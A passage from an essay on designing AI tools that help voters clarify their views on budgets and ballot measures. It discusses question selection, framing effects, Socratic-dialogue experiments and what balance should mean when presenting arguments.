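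OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.57 per cent of the tasks. Half the tasks needed no intervention, and 303 of its 321 errors were on these. It got about 14 per cent of them wrong, compared with less than 1 per cent of the tasks that called for a question or a changed requirement. Anthropic's Claude-5-Sonnet made more errors, 551, but 468 of them were on tasks where it should have acted.

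The problem seems fairly easy to reduce. On half of the tasks, Li and colleagues spelled out exactly what an answer should contain, which raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy from 92.6 to 94.6 per cent. When they also asked for evidence, such as the best option under each possible ranking, accuracy reached 97.6 per cent. Designers of a civic system could likewise have the model work out what each possible reply would change before it asks Joan anything.

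None of the tasks concerned politics, though. They listed every option, whereas a voter also has to find out what her options are. The tasks about preferences left out only one comparison, while a voter has many gaps at once. The tasks also came with a rule for judging which changes to the requirements were acceptable, and Joan has no such rule for her budget.

### Ways to find six million dollars

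Spending on care plus all other spending must equal taxes plus borrowing. Joan wants 36 + 70 on one side and allows 100 + 0 on the other, so she is $6 million short. There are four simple repairs:

- accept $6 million more in taxes;
- accept $6 million of cuts elsewhere, which would take 30 per cent of the roads budget or 60 per cent of the libraries budget;
- accept $6 million of borrowing, and again every following year, because care is a running cost;
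- give up the extra $6 million for care.

She can also mix them. In whole millions, there are 84 ways to divide the gap among the four concessions, counting the simple repairs.

Under the rule, the system should propose the smallest repair, so it needs a way to compare repairs. Li and colleagues mostly count changes. Every impossible task in their benchmark needs only one change, and their scoring does not compare different kinds of change. In the apartment tasks, for instance, a model may raise either the rent limit or the commuting limit without anyone deciding how many dollars a minute is worth. By that count, Joan's four simple repairs tie.

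To break the tie, someone has to decide how bad each concession is. One way is to give each concession a weight per million dollars, multiply it by the millions involved, and add up the results, but four sets of weights give four different answers.

| Tax rise | Cuts elsewhere | Borrowing | Less care | Cheapest repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Raise taxes by $6 million |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | Cut other services by $6 million |
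| 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | Borrow $6 million |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Drop the extra care |

In the compromise, Joan gives up the whole $6 million on whichever concession has the lowest weight, so whoever sets the weights decides the outcome. The first two rows differ only in that the weights 2 and 3 are swapped, and Joan might never see the weights. The outcome also depends on the formula. If the penalty for each concession rises with the square of the amount, equal weights have her give up $1.5 million on each of the four.

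Researchers could try to learn the right formula from people's choices. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) reports experiments in which people compared budgets that fell short of their ideal. Two of the measures it considers can rank the same budgets differently. For example, a resident's ideal might be her town's present split of $10 million for libraries, $30 million for care and $60 million for everything else. Plan X moves $8 million from libraries to care, and plan Y moves $10 million from everything else to care. X is closer to her ideal by straight-line distance (11.3 against 14.1), which squares the gaps, adds them and takes the root. Y is closer by Kullback–Leibler divergence (0.02 against 0.09), which depends on proportions, because X cuts the libraries' money by four-fifths.

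With three spending areas and a national budget, most participants with consistent answers favored the Kullback–Leibler measure. With a municipal budget, most favored straight-line distance. The researchers suggest that people are more willing to severely underfund one service in a town than in a whole country. Weights that suit people in one setting may therefore be wrong in another, even before allowing for differences between residents.

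A language model might also supply the weights without anyone choosing them. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which people's allocations moved towards the model's political bias, even among people who had started with different preferences. Knowing about AI beforehand reduced the effect but did not remove it.

The benchmark specifies how much each repair counts against a solution, but Joan hasn't worked out how much she would mind each one. The system can show her that her wants conflict and list the repairs, including mixtures, but as the earlier discussion of consistency suggested, it has no basis for choosing one. The contradiction shows a comparison she hasn't made yet, so the system has to ask which concession she would mind least. If she is choosing among the four simple repairs, three comparisons are enough to find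 it, without ranking the others.

### Do voters want something for nothing?

Political scientists have long suspected that many voters resemble Joan, and polls seem to support this. In a September YouGov survey, 56 per cent of Britons thought the government was spending too little on services. When asked how the government should balance the books if it had to, 44 per cent preferred spending cuts, 23 per cent tax rises and 12 per cent more borrowing.

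Because 56 and 44 add up to 100, the people who want more spending and those who would cut it could be entirely different groups. The public would then look contradictory even though each person's views were consistent. Some overlap is likely, but these totals cannot show how many people want better services and also refuse to pay for them.

Before the British government's Spring Statement in 2025, YouGov asked separately about spending, taxes and borrowing. The most common combination, chosen by 11 per cent, was to cut all three, which is arithmetically possible as long as spending falls by more than taxes. YouGov's *Ahead of the 2026 Budget, the public are divided on tax* (2026) found that by October 2026 people were more likely than a year earlier to want lower taxes and less spending on services, which is also consistent. A system that treated every wish for lower taxes as a contradiction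 would waste these people's time and probably annoy them.

Barnes, Blumenau and Lauderdale, in *Measuring Attitudes towards Public Spending using a Multivariate Tax Summary Experiment*, attribute much of the apparent contradiction in people's views on tax and spending to the survey questions. Most people would like more services and lower taxes, other things being equal, and a survey that asks about each separately gives them no reason to choose. People may also believe that the government could pay for services by cutting waste, or expect somebody else to pay. Joan might hold either belief. If she thinks the town wastes $6 million a year, her wants are compatible, and she needs evidence about waste. If by "no tax rise" she means no rise for people on her income, a tax on large properties might satisfy her. The system should find out what she means before telling her she has contradicted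 herself.

Surveys that force a trade-off get more orderly answers. The American National Election Studies' *1995 Pilot Study* had 486 respondents and included 12 questions on such trade-offs. Each paired a change in domestic spending, defence spending, taxes or the deficit with an offsetting change elsewhere. Hansen (1998) analysed the answers in *Individuals, Institutions, and Public Preferences over Public Finance* and found that preferences were remarkably well structured and overwhelmingly favoured existing policy.

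Someone who rejects every way of paying for more care is consistent and has in effect chosen the fourth repair, but she may not realise it. If Joan turned down the tax rise, the cuts and the borrowing, the system should tell her that this leaves care at $30 million and check that she accepts it.

Barnes and her co-authors got a different result in Britain. They showed people the current pattern of tax and spending next to an alternative that changed three areas of spending and, in two-thirds of cases, the tax level. The changes always balanced. On average, people were willing to pay more tax for large increases in major services. In a second survey, more people backed the package the researchers had estimated from these choices than the status quo, though by a smaller margin than predicted. The method estimates the preferences of a population, so the council could use it to learn roughly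 what residents like Joan want. The council couldn't learn what Joan herself wants, because each person answers too few questions.

In a 2025 University of Maryland exercise, 1,214 American adults read arguments for and against various proposals and set their own federal budgets, watching the deficit change as they went. The Program for Public Consultation's *National Survey Finds Americans Favor a Federal Budget Completely Different* reports that the majority's choices cut the deficit by $703 billion, with more than 90 per cent of the reduction coming from tax increases. This reduction was more than a third of the $1.9 trillion deficit projected in the questionnaire (Program for Public Consultation, 2025).

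Because the exercise forced trade-offs, these participants could hardly ask for something for nothing, but most of the bill went to other people. Higher tax rates on incomes above $200,000, higher taxes on the same people's investment gains and a new tax on fortunes above $50 million would together raise $630 billion. The designers' choice of which running total to show may also have affected the result, since people who watch a deficit figure change are likely to give it some weight. A running count of elderly people waiting for care might have led to a different budget.

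### Leaving a conflict unresolved

Suppose Joan has ruled out taxes and borrowing, and must choose between more care and the library hours it would replace. She has the facts and has thought about the choice, but can't rank one above the other. A system that follows Li's rule would keep asking her because her answer decides the outcome, even though there may be no answer to find.

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives his example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Making the legal career slightly better doesn't seem to settle the choice. It would if the two careers were exactly equal, just as an extra dollar settles a choice between two equal piles of money.

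A system can use the same idea to test whether Joan is merely indifferent between expanding care and keeping the library as it is. If she is, she should prefer a plan for care that spares the library one more hour a week. If she still can't choose, something other than indifference is making the choice hard.

Philosophers disagree about what is going on when neither of two options seems better and they don't seem equal either. Some think the options are comparable but we don't know enough to compare them. Others, including John Broome, think that "better" is vague in the way that "bald" is, so in borderline cases there is no fact about which option is better. Ruth Chang proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". Mozart and Michelangelo differ too much to be equally creative, but she thinks we can still compare them. Her argument uses a line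 of sculptors that runs from Michelangelo to someone clearly less creative than Mozart, with each sculptor slightly less creative than the one before. Chang argues that no small step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so if Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, he is comparable with Michelangelo too. A sceptic could reply that small steps add up, as they do when a man loses his hair one strand at a time.

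If the trouble is ignorance, more facts might help Joan, but on the other accounts she could know everything relevant and still be stuck. A system can't settle that debate, but it can find out where she gets stuck. Perhaps she would accept a library cut of up to $1 million for the sake of better care, would refuse one of more than $4 million, and can't decide in between. Recording that range describes her view more accurately than recording a yes or a no. It also lets the system check whether her ambivalence matters. If the council is proposing to cut the libraries by $500,000, it doesn't, because she would accept a cut of that size.

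Mixed feelings also don't always mean that someone is undecided. The encyclopedia gives the example of choosing two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate. You may clearly prefer the vanilla and still miss the chocolate, because more vanilla doesn't replace it. Joan can likewise support the care plan and be sorry about the library, and a system would be wrong to treat her regret as a contradiction.

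Joan may even object to the comparison itself. Elizabeth Anderson argues that we sometimes have no good reason to rank two goods overall, for example because they play such different roles in our thinking that comparing them makes no sense. Joan might feel that way about her neighbour's care and her grandchildren's library. Chang replies that we sometimes have to compare such things anyway, and a budget seems a clear case. The council will fund one or the other whether or not Joan can rank them, and if the question goes to a ballot, she has one vote.

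Whether she can justify that vote depends on what a justified choice requires. If she must pick an option that is at least as good as every alternative, she can't justify either vote. The economist Amartya Sen calls this standard optimisation. He contrasts it with maximisation, which only requires that no alternative be better, and by that standard she can justify either vote. Chang adds that when reasons don't settle a choice, a person can commit herself to one option and so give herself a reason to stick to it.

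Sen's standard lets Joan vote with a clear conscience, but she is still as easy to steer as Colin, who voted yes because he heard about flooding last. Whichever way she was steered, her answer would look reasonable afterwards. The system should tell her that both votes fit what she has said and leave the choice to her.

She could also end up worse off over several votes. Say she chooses the library over a $6 million increase in care. A year later she chooses a $5 million increase over the library, and the year after that she goes back to the library, which now opens for fewer hours. Each choice is defensible, but she ends up with a worse version of what she first chose. Broome says she may change her mind as long as she disowns the earlier choice. A system that kept a record of her votes, with her permission, could remind her of the last one and ask whether she still stands by it.

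If a citizen is ambivalent, a consultation can accept the whole range as her answer, or a plain statement that she is torn. A ballot doesn't allow either answer, and if she leaves the question blank, the other voters will choose the budget the council adopts.

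## Asking questions without supplying the answers

Suppose the system has found a gap in Joan's view that could change the outcome, such as which concession she would mind least, and now has to choose and word a question. The question will affect what Joan thinks about before she answers, even though asking seems safer than arguing because a question contains no advice and she supplies the answer herself.

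### The most informative question

A standard method is to choose the question with the largest expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce the system's uncertainty on average. Call each possible set of preferences a profile, θ, and let p(θ) be the probability that the system gives it. The system's uncertainty, in bits, is

H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ).

The expected gain from a question q is the uncertainty before asking, minus the average uncertainty afterwards over all the possible answers a:

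EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ p(a | q) H(θ | q, a).

The system works this out for every question it might ask, asks the one with the highest value, updates its probabilities and starts again.

Joan could close the $6 million gap through higher taxes, cuts elsewhere, borrowing or giving up the extra care. If the system assigns each option an equal chance of being the one she minds least, it has two bits of uncertainty. Asking "Would you rather the town raised more money or spent less?" separates taxes and borrowing from cuts and giving up the extra care. Either answer leaves two equally likely options, so the question reduces the uncertainty by one bit.

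"Is a tax rise what you would mind least?" gains less information. A yes would identify Joan's profile but has only a one in four chance, and a no would leave three profiles and 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty left is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the gain is 0.81 bits. The system therefore asks the first question, and then one more to separate the remaining two profiles. These figures assume that Joan always answers according to her profile. If she did so only four times in five, the first question would gain just 0.28 bits.

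Other systems learn from examples which question to ask. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) describes one that asks people about their taste in films. The researchers started with complete profiles of film viewers, which a language model had written from the viewers' ratings. They deleted one piece of each profile at a time, the most specific first, and trained a model to ask the question that would restore the missing piece. The model learned to ask about general tastes, such as genres, before specific ones. To evaluate it, the researchers had a second model play the viewer and answer from the full profile, or say "I don't know" if it held no answer. They then compared the profile rebuilt from these answers with the original.

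Both methods assume that the person already has a preference to discover. That is reasonable for someone who has rated many films, but Joan may never have compared borrowing with cuts. If she makes up an answer on the spot, the calculation still counts it as a full bit of information. The system becomes more certain about her view even though she had none, and it uses her invented answer to choose the next question. A designer could add a profile for people with no view, but one confident answer from such a person looks the same as an answer from someone who has a view.

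The designer also has to list the profiles. If Joan thinks the town could cover the shortfall by cutting waste, none of the four describes her. A profile that isn't on the list keeps a probability of zero whatever she says, so the system will steadily assign more probability to a profile that is wrong. An open question such as "What would you do about the shortfall?" lets her mention waste, though its expected gain is hard to calculate because the system has to predict everything she might say.

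Even with a complete list, the formula gives the same score to questions that divide the list equally well. "Should other residents give something up this year so that people get more care?" also gains one bit, because it separates taxes and cuts from borrowing and less care. But it makes Joan think about neighbours who need help, rather than about how much the town spends, as the first question does.

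### What comes to mind first

Query theory, which Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed in 2007, suggests why the difference could matter. It holds that people construct a preference by silently asking and answering a series of questions one at a time, such as "What are the reasons for owning this?" and "What are the reasons against?" The first question brings up the most reasons, and having those in mind makes it harder to recall reasons on the other side.

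The theory was an attempt to explain the endowment effect, which is that people usually want more money to give up a mug than they would pay for the same mug. Supposedly sellers think first about why the mug is worth having, while buyers think first about why it isn't. To test this, researchers ask people to list their reasons in the order they occur to them, and then calculate

score = 2 (median position of reasons against − median position of reasons for) / number of reasons.

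Someone who lists three reasons for owning the mug and then three against has median positions of 2 and 5, and scores 2 × 3 / 6 = 1. The reverse order scores −1. In the endowment experiments, sellers scored 0.62 and buyers 0.26. Both scores are above zero, so both groups tended to begin with reasons in favour, but the sellers did so more consistently.

When the experimenters told people to begin with the side they would normally have left until later, the price gap between buyers and sellers shrank or disappeared. This is better evidence that the order caused the gap than these scores alone, because people who value a mug more might naturally think of its merits first.

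David Hardisty, Johnson and Elke Weber later applied the theory to a political question. They had Americans choose between products, some of which carried a surcharge for their carbon emissions. Republicans and independents liked the surcharge less when it was called a tax than when it was called an offset, while Democrats' choices did not depend on the label. The word "tax" apparently made only some people think of objections first. If a system's designers all share the same politics, they may therefore not notice the effect of a word.

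Colin heard six considerations about storm drains and followed the last three. This doesn't conflict with query theory, which is about reasons people retrieve for themselves. The reasons someone has just heard may be freshest in her mind, but when she comes up with reasons herself, the first ones she thinks of have the advantage.

Designers of a dialogue influence people when they decide where it starts. *Building an AI Reflection Agent for Policy Deliberation* (Ji, Wang and Wang, 2023) describes an agent built around three broad questions: what the user knows about the topic, whether she has any personal experience of it, and what her views are. A voter whose basement has flooded would think about the basement before she gave an opinion on the drains, and might never consider the property tax. Asking for her view first would avoid this, but she might then spend the rest of the conversation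 defending it.

### Assumptions inside a question

A leading question suggests its own answer, as in "Don't you think the county has put this off for long enough?" A presupposition is harder to spot, because anyone who answers the question directly accepts it. "How much more flooding would you accept to save $90 a year?" presupposes that flooding will increase if the measure fails. A voter who answers "none" or "a little" has accepted that premise. The system could instead ask, "What do you expect to happen if the measure fails?"

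A series of reasonable questions can also be one-sided. If the system asks "How would that work in practice?" only when people plan to vote no, it casts doubt on just their side of the argument. Looking at each question separately would not reveal this, so a designer would have to check whether the system asks people with the opposite view something equally demanding.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sets out detailed rules to prevent this. The study tested the first half of the AI Reflector that Revel, one of the paper's senior authors, had proposed with Pénigaud. This version is non-directive, meaning that it has no position to defend. It may ask once for the main consideration behind a person's view, but must not keep asking for more reasons on the same side. It may also raise a competing consideration, but not a string of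 objections. It must not praise or criticise the view, or try to make it less extreme. If the person asks for a fact, it suggests a search she could do herself.

The last rule requires the model to pick one consideration out of the many it could mention. The reflector may also choose assumptions in the person's reasoning to point out. Whoever runs a consultation can influence these choices too. *DELIBERATION.IO* (Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source platform on which organisers can add a Socratic dialogue, a conversation that mostly consists of questions about the user's reasoning. Organisers can edit the prompts for AI discussions and don't need technical skill to set up a consultation.

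### Balance in counselling

Counsellors have long worked with people who want incompatible things, such as a heavy drinker who wants both to stop and to carry on. The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing as a way of talking to such people without lecturing them. The counsellor asks open questions, listens, and reflects back what the client has said.

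Li, Qian and colleagues include motivational interviewing among the non-directive traditions behind their reflector. But it is less non-directive in its aim than in its manner, because the counsellor usually wants the client to change and draws out the client's own reasons for doing so. A counsellor who asks "What worries you about your drinking?" invites only reasons to stop. A system could do the same to a voter by repeatedly asking what worries her about floods, without offering any facts or arguments. She would probably endorse the answer she reached, since every reason for it was her own. It would still be persuasion, because the designer had chosen that answer in advance.

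Sometimes a counsellor should not favour either outcome, for instance when a client is deciding whether to donate a kidney. One alternative is a decisional balance, in which the client explores the reasons for and against equally thoroughly. Miller and Gary Rose compared the two approaches in a 2015 review. They considered the balance appropriate for a counsellor who wants to stay neutral, but they also found evidence that it tends to reduce commitment to change in people who are still ambivalent, so exploring both sides equally can still influence the client.

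Zaller and Feldman's model suggests one reason. In their example, 80 per cent of the woman's considerations favour more public spending. If a system asks her for three reasons on each side, the reasons on her mind when she answers will be evenly split, which may make her feel more torn than she is. The same exercise could help her if she leans one way only because she has never thought about the other side, but the system can't tell whether that is so from the 80 per cent figure alone.

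Most of the counselling evidence is about habits like drinking, and it may not apply to ballot measures. If it did, balanced questioning would tend to favour the status quo whenever hesitant supporters of a measure responded by voting no. It would also tend to pull people with one-sided views towards the middle.

### The Stanford experiments

Socratic dialogue does seem to have this moderating effect. Enríquez, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, released the working paper *Beyond argumentation* in October 2025. It reports two preregistered experiments on deliberation.io, with 5,000 participants altogether. The first was about gun regulation based on mental health, and compared Socratic dialogue with three other activities. Braley (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, registered a trial with the same platform, topic and activities, and describes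 them as follows:

- Socratic dialogue, in which a model asks open questions about the participant's argument and gives no opinion of its own;
- reflective writing, in which participants write four or five sentences in support of their view without any AI;
- emotional regulation, in which a model asks how they feel about the issue and helps them take a calmer perspective;
- grammar correction, in which a model improves the wording of their argument but leaves the content alone.

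Braley's plan also included a group that waited two minutes, about as long as a dialogue would take. Participants were to mark their position on a scale from −5 to +5. Braley filed the plan on 26 February 2025, but it lists 6 February as the start of the intervention, so the researchers may already have had some data.

In the first experiment, people with extreme positions moderated them significantly more after Socratic dialogue than after the other three activities. The comparison matters because someone who starts at +5 can only stay there or move inwards, so some apparent moderation would occur by chance after any activity, including grammar correction.

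The second experiment compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID requirements. The dialogue again moderated the views of people with extreme positions. These people also gave more to causes associated with the other party and endorsed fewer extreme comments, which is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on how they marked a scale. The effects were largest on abortion, where the two parties' supporters had agreed most at the start.

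After a month, only some of the moderation remained. It hardly spread to issues people hadn't discussed, so the dialogue doesn't seem to have made them more moderate in general.

Participants felt as much agency after Socratic dialogue as after the other activities, and Enríquez takes this as a sign that the dialogue preserved their autonomy. The result does suggest that people didn't feel pushed. But Colin would also have reported a normal sense of agency, because he couldn't have known that a different order would have changed his vote.

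### Is moderation clarification?

Enríquez's analysis of the transcripts suggests that people moderated their positions because they considered other perspectives more, not because their arguments improved. This supports the view that the dialogue clarified something. The prompts asked people for arguments for their own position, which, according to query theory, should have hardened it, so the follow-up questions must have led many of them to consider the other side too. The effects were also strongest in people who rarely dealt with supporters of the other party and may never have heard its better arguments.

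But the effects were also concentrated among people who had low confidence in their initial view or who readily took cues from political leaders. These people may have the most to gain from thinking aloud, though they may equally be the most likely to take a string of questions as a hint that they should be less sure of themselves.

Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, criticise measuring success by movement towards the midpoint. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale about immigration may have reconsidered, but she may also be tired or have deferred to a partner who seemed to know more, and the scale gives the same reading in each case. They argue that people often start from coherent but incompatible values on issues such as abortion, and that there may be no principled middle ground.

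Their objection applies to one of the two primary outcomes in Braley's plan, movement from an extreme stance towards the middle. The other was the thoughtfulness of people's arguments. Measuring moderation in an experiment does no harm, but training a system to score well on it would reward whatever questions weakened people's convictions, including sound convictions. A move from +5 to +3 might not change anyone's vote, but it would change the result of a consultation that averaged people's ratings.

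The experiment by Li, Qian and colleagues helps separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the conversation. They asked 1,173 Americans about one of three policies each, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. One group spent seven minutes with the AI reflector. Another spent the same time writing alone about the same three questions, which covered their current view, what they knew or were assuming, and how someone who disagreed might argue. A third group watched an unrelated video.

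| Activity | Changed their rating | Switched between for, neutral and against |
|---|---|---|
| AI reflector | 30.1% | 13.8% |
| Writing alone | 23.0% | 7.4% |
| Unrelated video | 17.4% | 6.4% |

The video group shows how much answers drift by themselves, and that drift accounts for more than half of the rating changes among people who talked to the AI. People who only wrote ended up with slightly more extreme views than those who watched the video. This result was exploratory and only just statistically significant, but together with Enríquez's comparison it suggests that the model's replies have an effect beyond that of the opening questions. People who used the reflector also reported understanding their opponents' reasons better than people in the other two groups did.

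Participants then discussed the policy in groups of three for ten minutes. By the end, the average person in each condition had moved by a similar amount, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale. Li, Qian and colleagues conclude that the reflector did not systematically steer people, though they accept that a carefully designed one still could. The similar averages are rather weak evidence, since people can move the same distance for different reasons. The direction of change did not differ between conditions either, which is more reassuring. But before the discussion, the reflector's users had moved further than the others, and a voter who goes straight from an AI conversation to the ballot has no group discussion to narrow that gap.

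In both studies, questions from an AI seem to lead some people to think about things they had been ignoring, which often weakens their opinions. Whether the questions also clarify those opinions depends on what people thought about. If someone at +5 learns that she had misunderstood the other side's proposal, her move to +3 is like Ruth's change of mind about the drains. If a different set of fair questions would have left her at +5, the system has probably steered her, even if most people would find +3 more reasonable.

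### CivicChats

In *CivicChats*, a team led by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, who advised Ji's project, describes a public tool it built for voters facing ballot measures. The user picks a measure and then one of three kinds of conversation. Question-and-answer mode explains what the measure does and sets out the main considerations without favouring a side. Argumentative mode presents strong arguments against the user's position. In reflective mode, the tool asks which values lie behind her reaction, what her position depends on and what would change it. She can record a yes, a no or "undecided" at any point and revise it later.

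Separating the modes lets the voter know what kind of conversation she is in. Hamid complained that he heard one side from a system he thought was covering both, and a user who had chosen argumentative mode would have little reason to make that complaint. The team wants the chatbot to be open about disagreeing and to avoid leading language. A second AI model checks whole conversations against these and similar requirements, so it could in principle catch a one-sided series of questions.

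The arguments an AI supplies seem to affect people. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, had 527 Americans argue either for or against their own view, most of them with a chatbot that took the opposite side. Among those who argued with the chatbot, people who defended their own view moved further towards the other side than people who argued against it, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. When people argued against their own view, the chatbot defended it, which may have offset some of the effect of the opposing reasons they came up with.

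Argumentative mode also needs a position to argue against, which an undecided voter doesn't have. Reflective mode seems better suited to her, but "What would change your view?" presupposes that she has one. If she says something just to answer the question, the chatbot may go on to find values behind an opinion she formed a minute ago. The chatbot could begin by asking whether she leans either way, and accept "no" as an answer.

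The university's article *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* reports that a preregistered user study is comparing the three modes with alternatives that don't involve a chatbot. The team plans to assess how well people understand a measure and its trade-offs, how confident they are in their decision, how well they justify it, and how stable these results are after a month. Moving people to the middle wouldn't in itself improve any of these results. But a voter whom the questions had steered to a yes could still understand the measure, feel sure of her vote, defend it well and hold the same view a month later.

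## Supplying facts and arguments

Questions can only draw on what a voter already knows, and someone who has never thought about storm drains may know almost nothing about them. She needs to hear what the loan would pay for, what it would cost her, and what people say for and against it. Even a tool designed to favour no side, as CivicChats is in its question-and-answer mode, can't tell her everything, so somebody has to choose which facts she hears, how many, and whose arguments.

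### Three meanings of balance

Most designers would promise a balanced selection, which could mean equal space for both sides, equally strong arguments on both sides, or weight for each claim in proportion to the evidence for it. Suppose the county has collected six arguments about its $200 million measure, and a panel of undecided residents has rated from 0 to 10 how much each one sways them.

- For yes: flood clean-ups cost the county more than the drains would (6); the drains would reach low-lying streets that earlier schemes missed (5); building costs are rising, so waiting is expensive (3).
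- For no: the county could apply for a state grant next year (6); the loan would add $90 a year to a typical tax bill (2); the drains wouldn't stop the flooding (1).

Ten engineering studies have examined whether the drains would work, and nine concluded that they would.

| Rule | Arguments for yes | Arguments for no |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space | Clean-up costs, low-lying streets, rising building costs | State grant, tax bill, drains won't work |
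| Equal strength | Clean-up costs, rising building costs | State grant, tax bill, drains won't work |
| Proportion to the evidence | Clean-up costs, low-lying streets, rising building costs, drains will probably work | State grant, tax bill |

If the county gives all six arguments equal space, the reader learns nothing about the nine studies. If it gives the two sides equal strength, it has to cut something, because the ratings add up to 14 for yes and 9 for no. Dropping the argument about the low-lying streets leaves nine points on each side, but Nell, whose house has flooded six times, needs that argument most. Dropping the clean-up costs and the claim that the drains won't work leaves eight points on each side, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either version. If the county presents the arguments in proportion to the evidence, it has to say that the drains will probably work and mention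 the dissenting study briefly, which turns an argument for no into an argument for yes.

Equal space is the easiest rule to check, since anyone can count words, but it lets a side fill its half with claims that are almost certainly false. Equal strength depends on who is on the panel rating the arguments. Homeowners would probably rate the argument about the tax bill higher than tenants would, and a bad argument may outscore a good one because it is more vivid. Under this rule a fair briefing also has to end in a tie, which handicaps whichever side has the better case. Following the evidence avoids these problems where there is evidence, but studies of drains can't settle whether $90 is a fair price for keeping a neighbour's house dry.

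It therefore seems sensible to follow the evidence on factual claims and give equal space to reasons that depend on what people value. Some arguments will be hard to sort because they mix the two. "The county can't be trusted with $200 million" is partly a forecast, which the county's past projects could support or undermine, and partly an attitude toward government.

The county could let the two campaigns write their own arguments, so that neither could complain that someone else had weakened its case. But the campaigns don't have much reason to mention a smaller loan that would repair only the worst drains. A model could add that option, but it might also write one side's arguments better than the other's, which only an audit of many briefings would reveal.

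Voters rarely look up facts they lack. *I Need a CAVAA* (Kamoen and Liebrecht, 2022) cites research on online voting questionnaires in which people had trouble understanding about one statement in five, but turned to a search engine for only 1.4 per cent of these problems. That is a reason to offer facts before the voter asks. But a long list of facts can sway the voter, because factual claims are part of what makes chatbots persuasive, as the researcher David Rand told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

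### Chatbots compared with web search

How well a chatbot informs people depends partly on how they would otherwise have looked things up. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the general election of July 2024. Among chatbot users, 32 per cent had sought political information from one before the election. The researchers estimated that this group made up as much as 13 per cent of eligible voters.

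They then ran an experiment in which 1,147 people rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Each person researched two randomly assigned topics, then rated all the statements again. Some used a search engine, while others used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral. The topics a person had not researched served as a comparison.

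Doing research increased people's belief in the true statements and reduced their belief in the false ones. In the team's statistical model, the gap in agreement between true and false statements was 0.67, and research widened it by 0.26. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed that gain by only 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.09 to 0.13, so a large difference in either direction is unlikely. Chatbot users were also a little quicker, taking 17.9 minutes on average compared with 19.8 for search engine users.

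Research with either a chatbot or web search also moved people towards progressive views on the topics. The chatbots therefore had almost no influence on opinion compared with web search, but some compared with no research. If the facts people learned support those views, the shift could be clarification. But language models learn from much the same internet that search engines index, so both could share a slant.

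In a second experiment, with 1,711 people, the team told GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction changed what people learned on average, but this offers limited reassurance because opposite effects can cancel out in an average.

The topics also suited the models. Newspapers have covered immigration for decades, whereas a county's storm drains may appear in a single engineering report. Most newer chatbots can search the web, so they can find that report, but also whatever an opponent of the drains has posted about it.

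### Decision aids in medicine

Facts help a voter decide only if she can connect them with what she cares about. Medicine has the best-tested tools for this. A patient decision aid, such as a booklet or a website, sets out the benefits and harms of each option and helps the patient work out which of them matter to her.

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review by Stacey and colleagues for the medical research network Cochrane, pooled 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. Compared with usual care, the aids raised patients' knowledge by about 12 points out of 100 and reduced indecision about their own values by about 8 points. Patients were also 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, so if 40 in 100 would do so with usual care, about 70 would with an aid. This finding is less certain because it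 comes from only 21 trials. The aids made no difference to how much people regretted their decisions.

Many patient decision aids include a values-clarification exercise. The patient might list pros and cons and mark the ones that matter to her, divide a fixed number of points among different outcomes, or read how several people decided and pick the one she identifies with. In multicriteria decision analysis, she rates each outcome and a program calculates which option best fits her ratings. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed trials of 43 such exercises. On average, they reduced the share of choices that conflicted with patients' stated values by four percentage points, and multicriteria decision analysis did better on this measure than the other methods.

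That success is somewhat circular. A patient who has just learned which treatment fits her ratings will probably choose it, and the researchers then count her choice as matching her values. If she made up the ratings on the spot, as people with constructed preferences do, the match is weak evidence of what she wants. Her own sense of whether her values are clear may not settle the matter either. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, found that an exercise improved the match without making patients feel any clearer about their values.

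Some exercises also changed what people chose. In one trial that Witteman's team reviewed, an exercise led more women who had previously had a caesarean to give birth vaginally. In another, an exercise reduced prostate cancer screening overall, but black men went for screening more often and white men less often. These patients may have discovered what they wanted, but the trials don't show whether a different exercise would have led them to choose differently.

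The results from medicine are hard to transfer to voting. A patient who chooses between two operations bears most of the consequences, so it makes sense to ask what matters to her. Asking a voter the same question about a ballot measure may lead her to think of her own basement and tax bill and forget about Nell's street. A patient can also learn from clinical trials how many people in 100 recover after each operation, but a voter has no such trials of the county's drains to consult.

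Doctors often have professional guidelines as well. In one trial in Witteman's review, people at risk of dislocating a shoulder more often chose the treatment the evidence recommended, and this was counted in the exercise's favour. Judging a civic tool by how often people voted the recommended way would make it a tool for persuasion.

### Matching voters with parties

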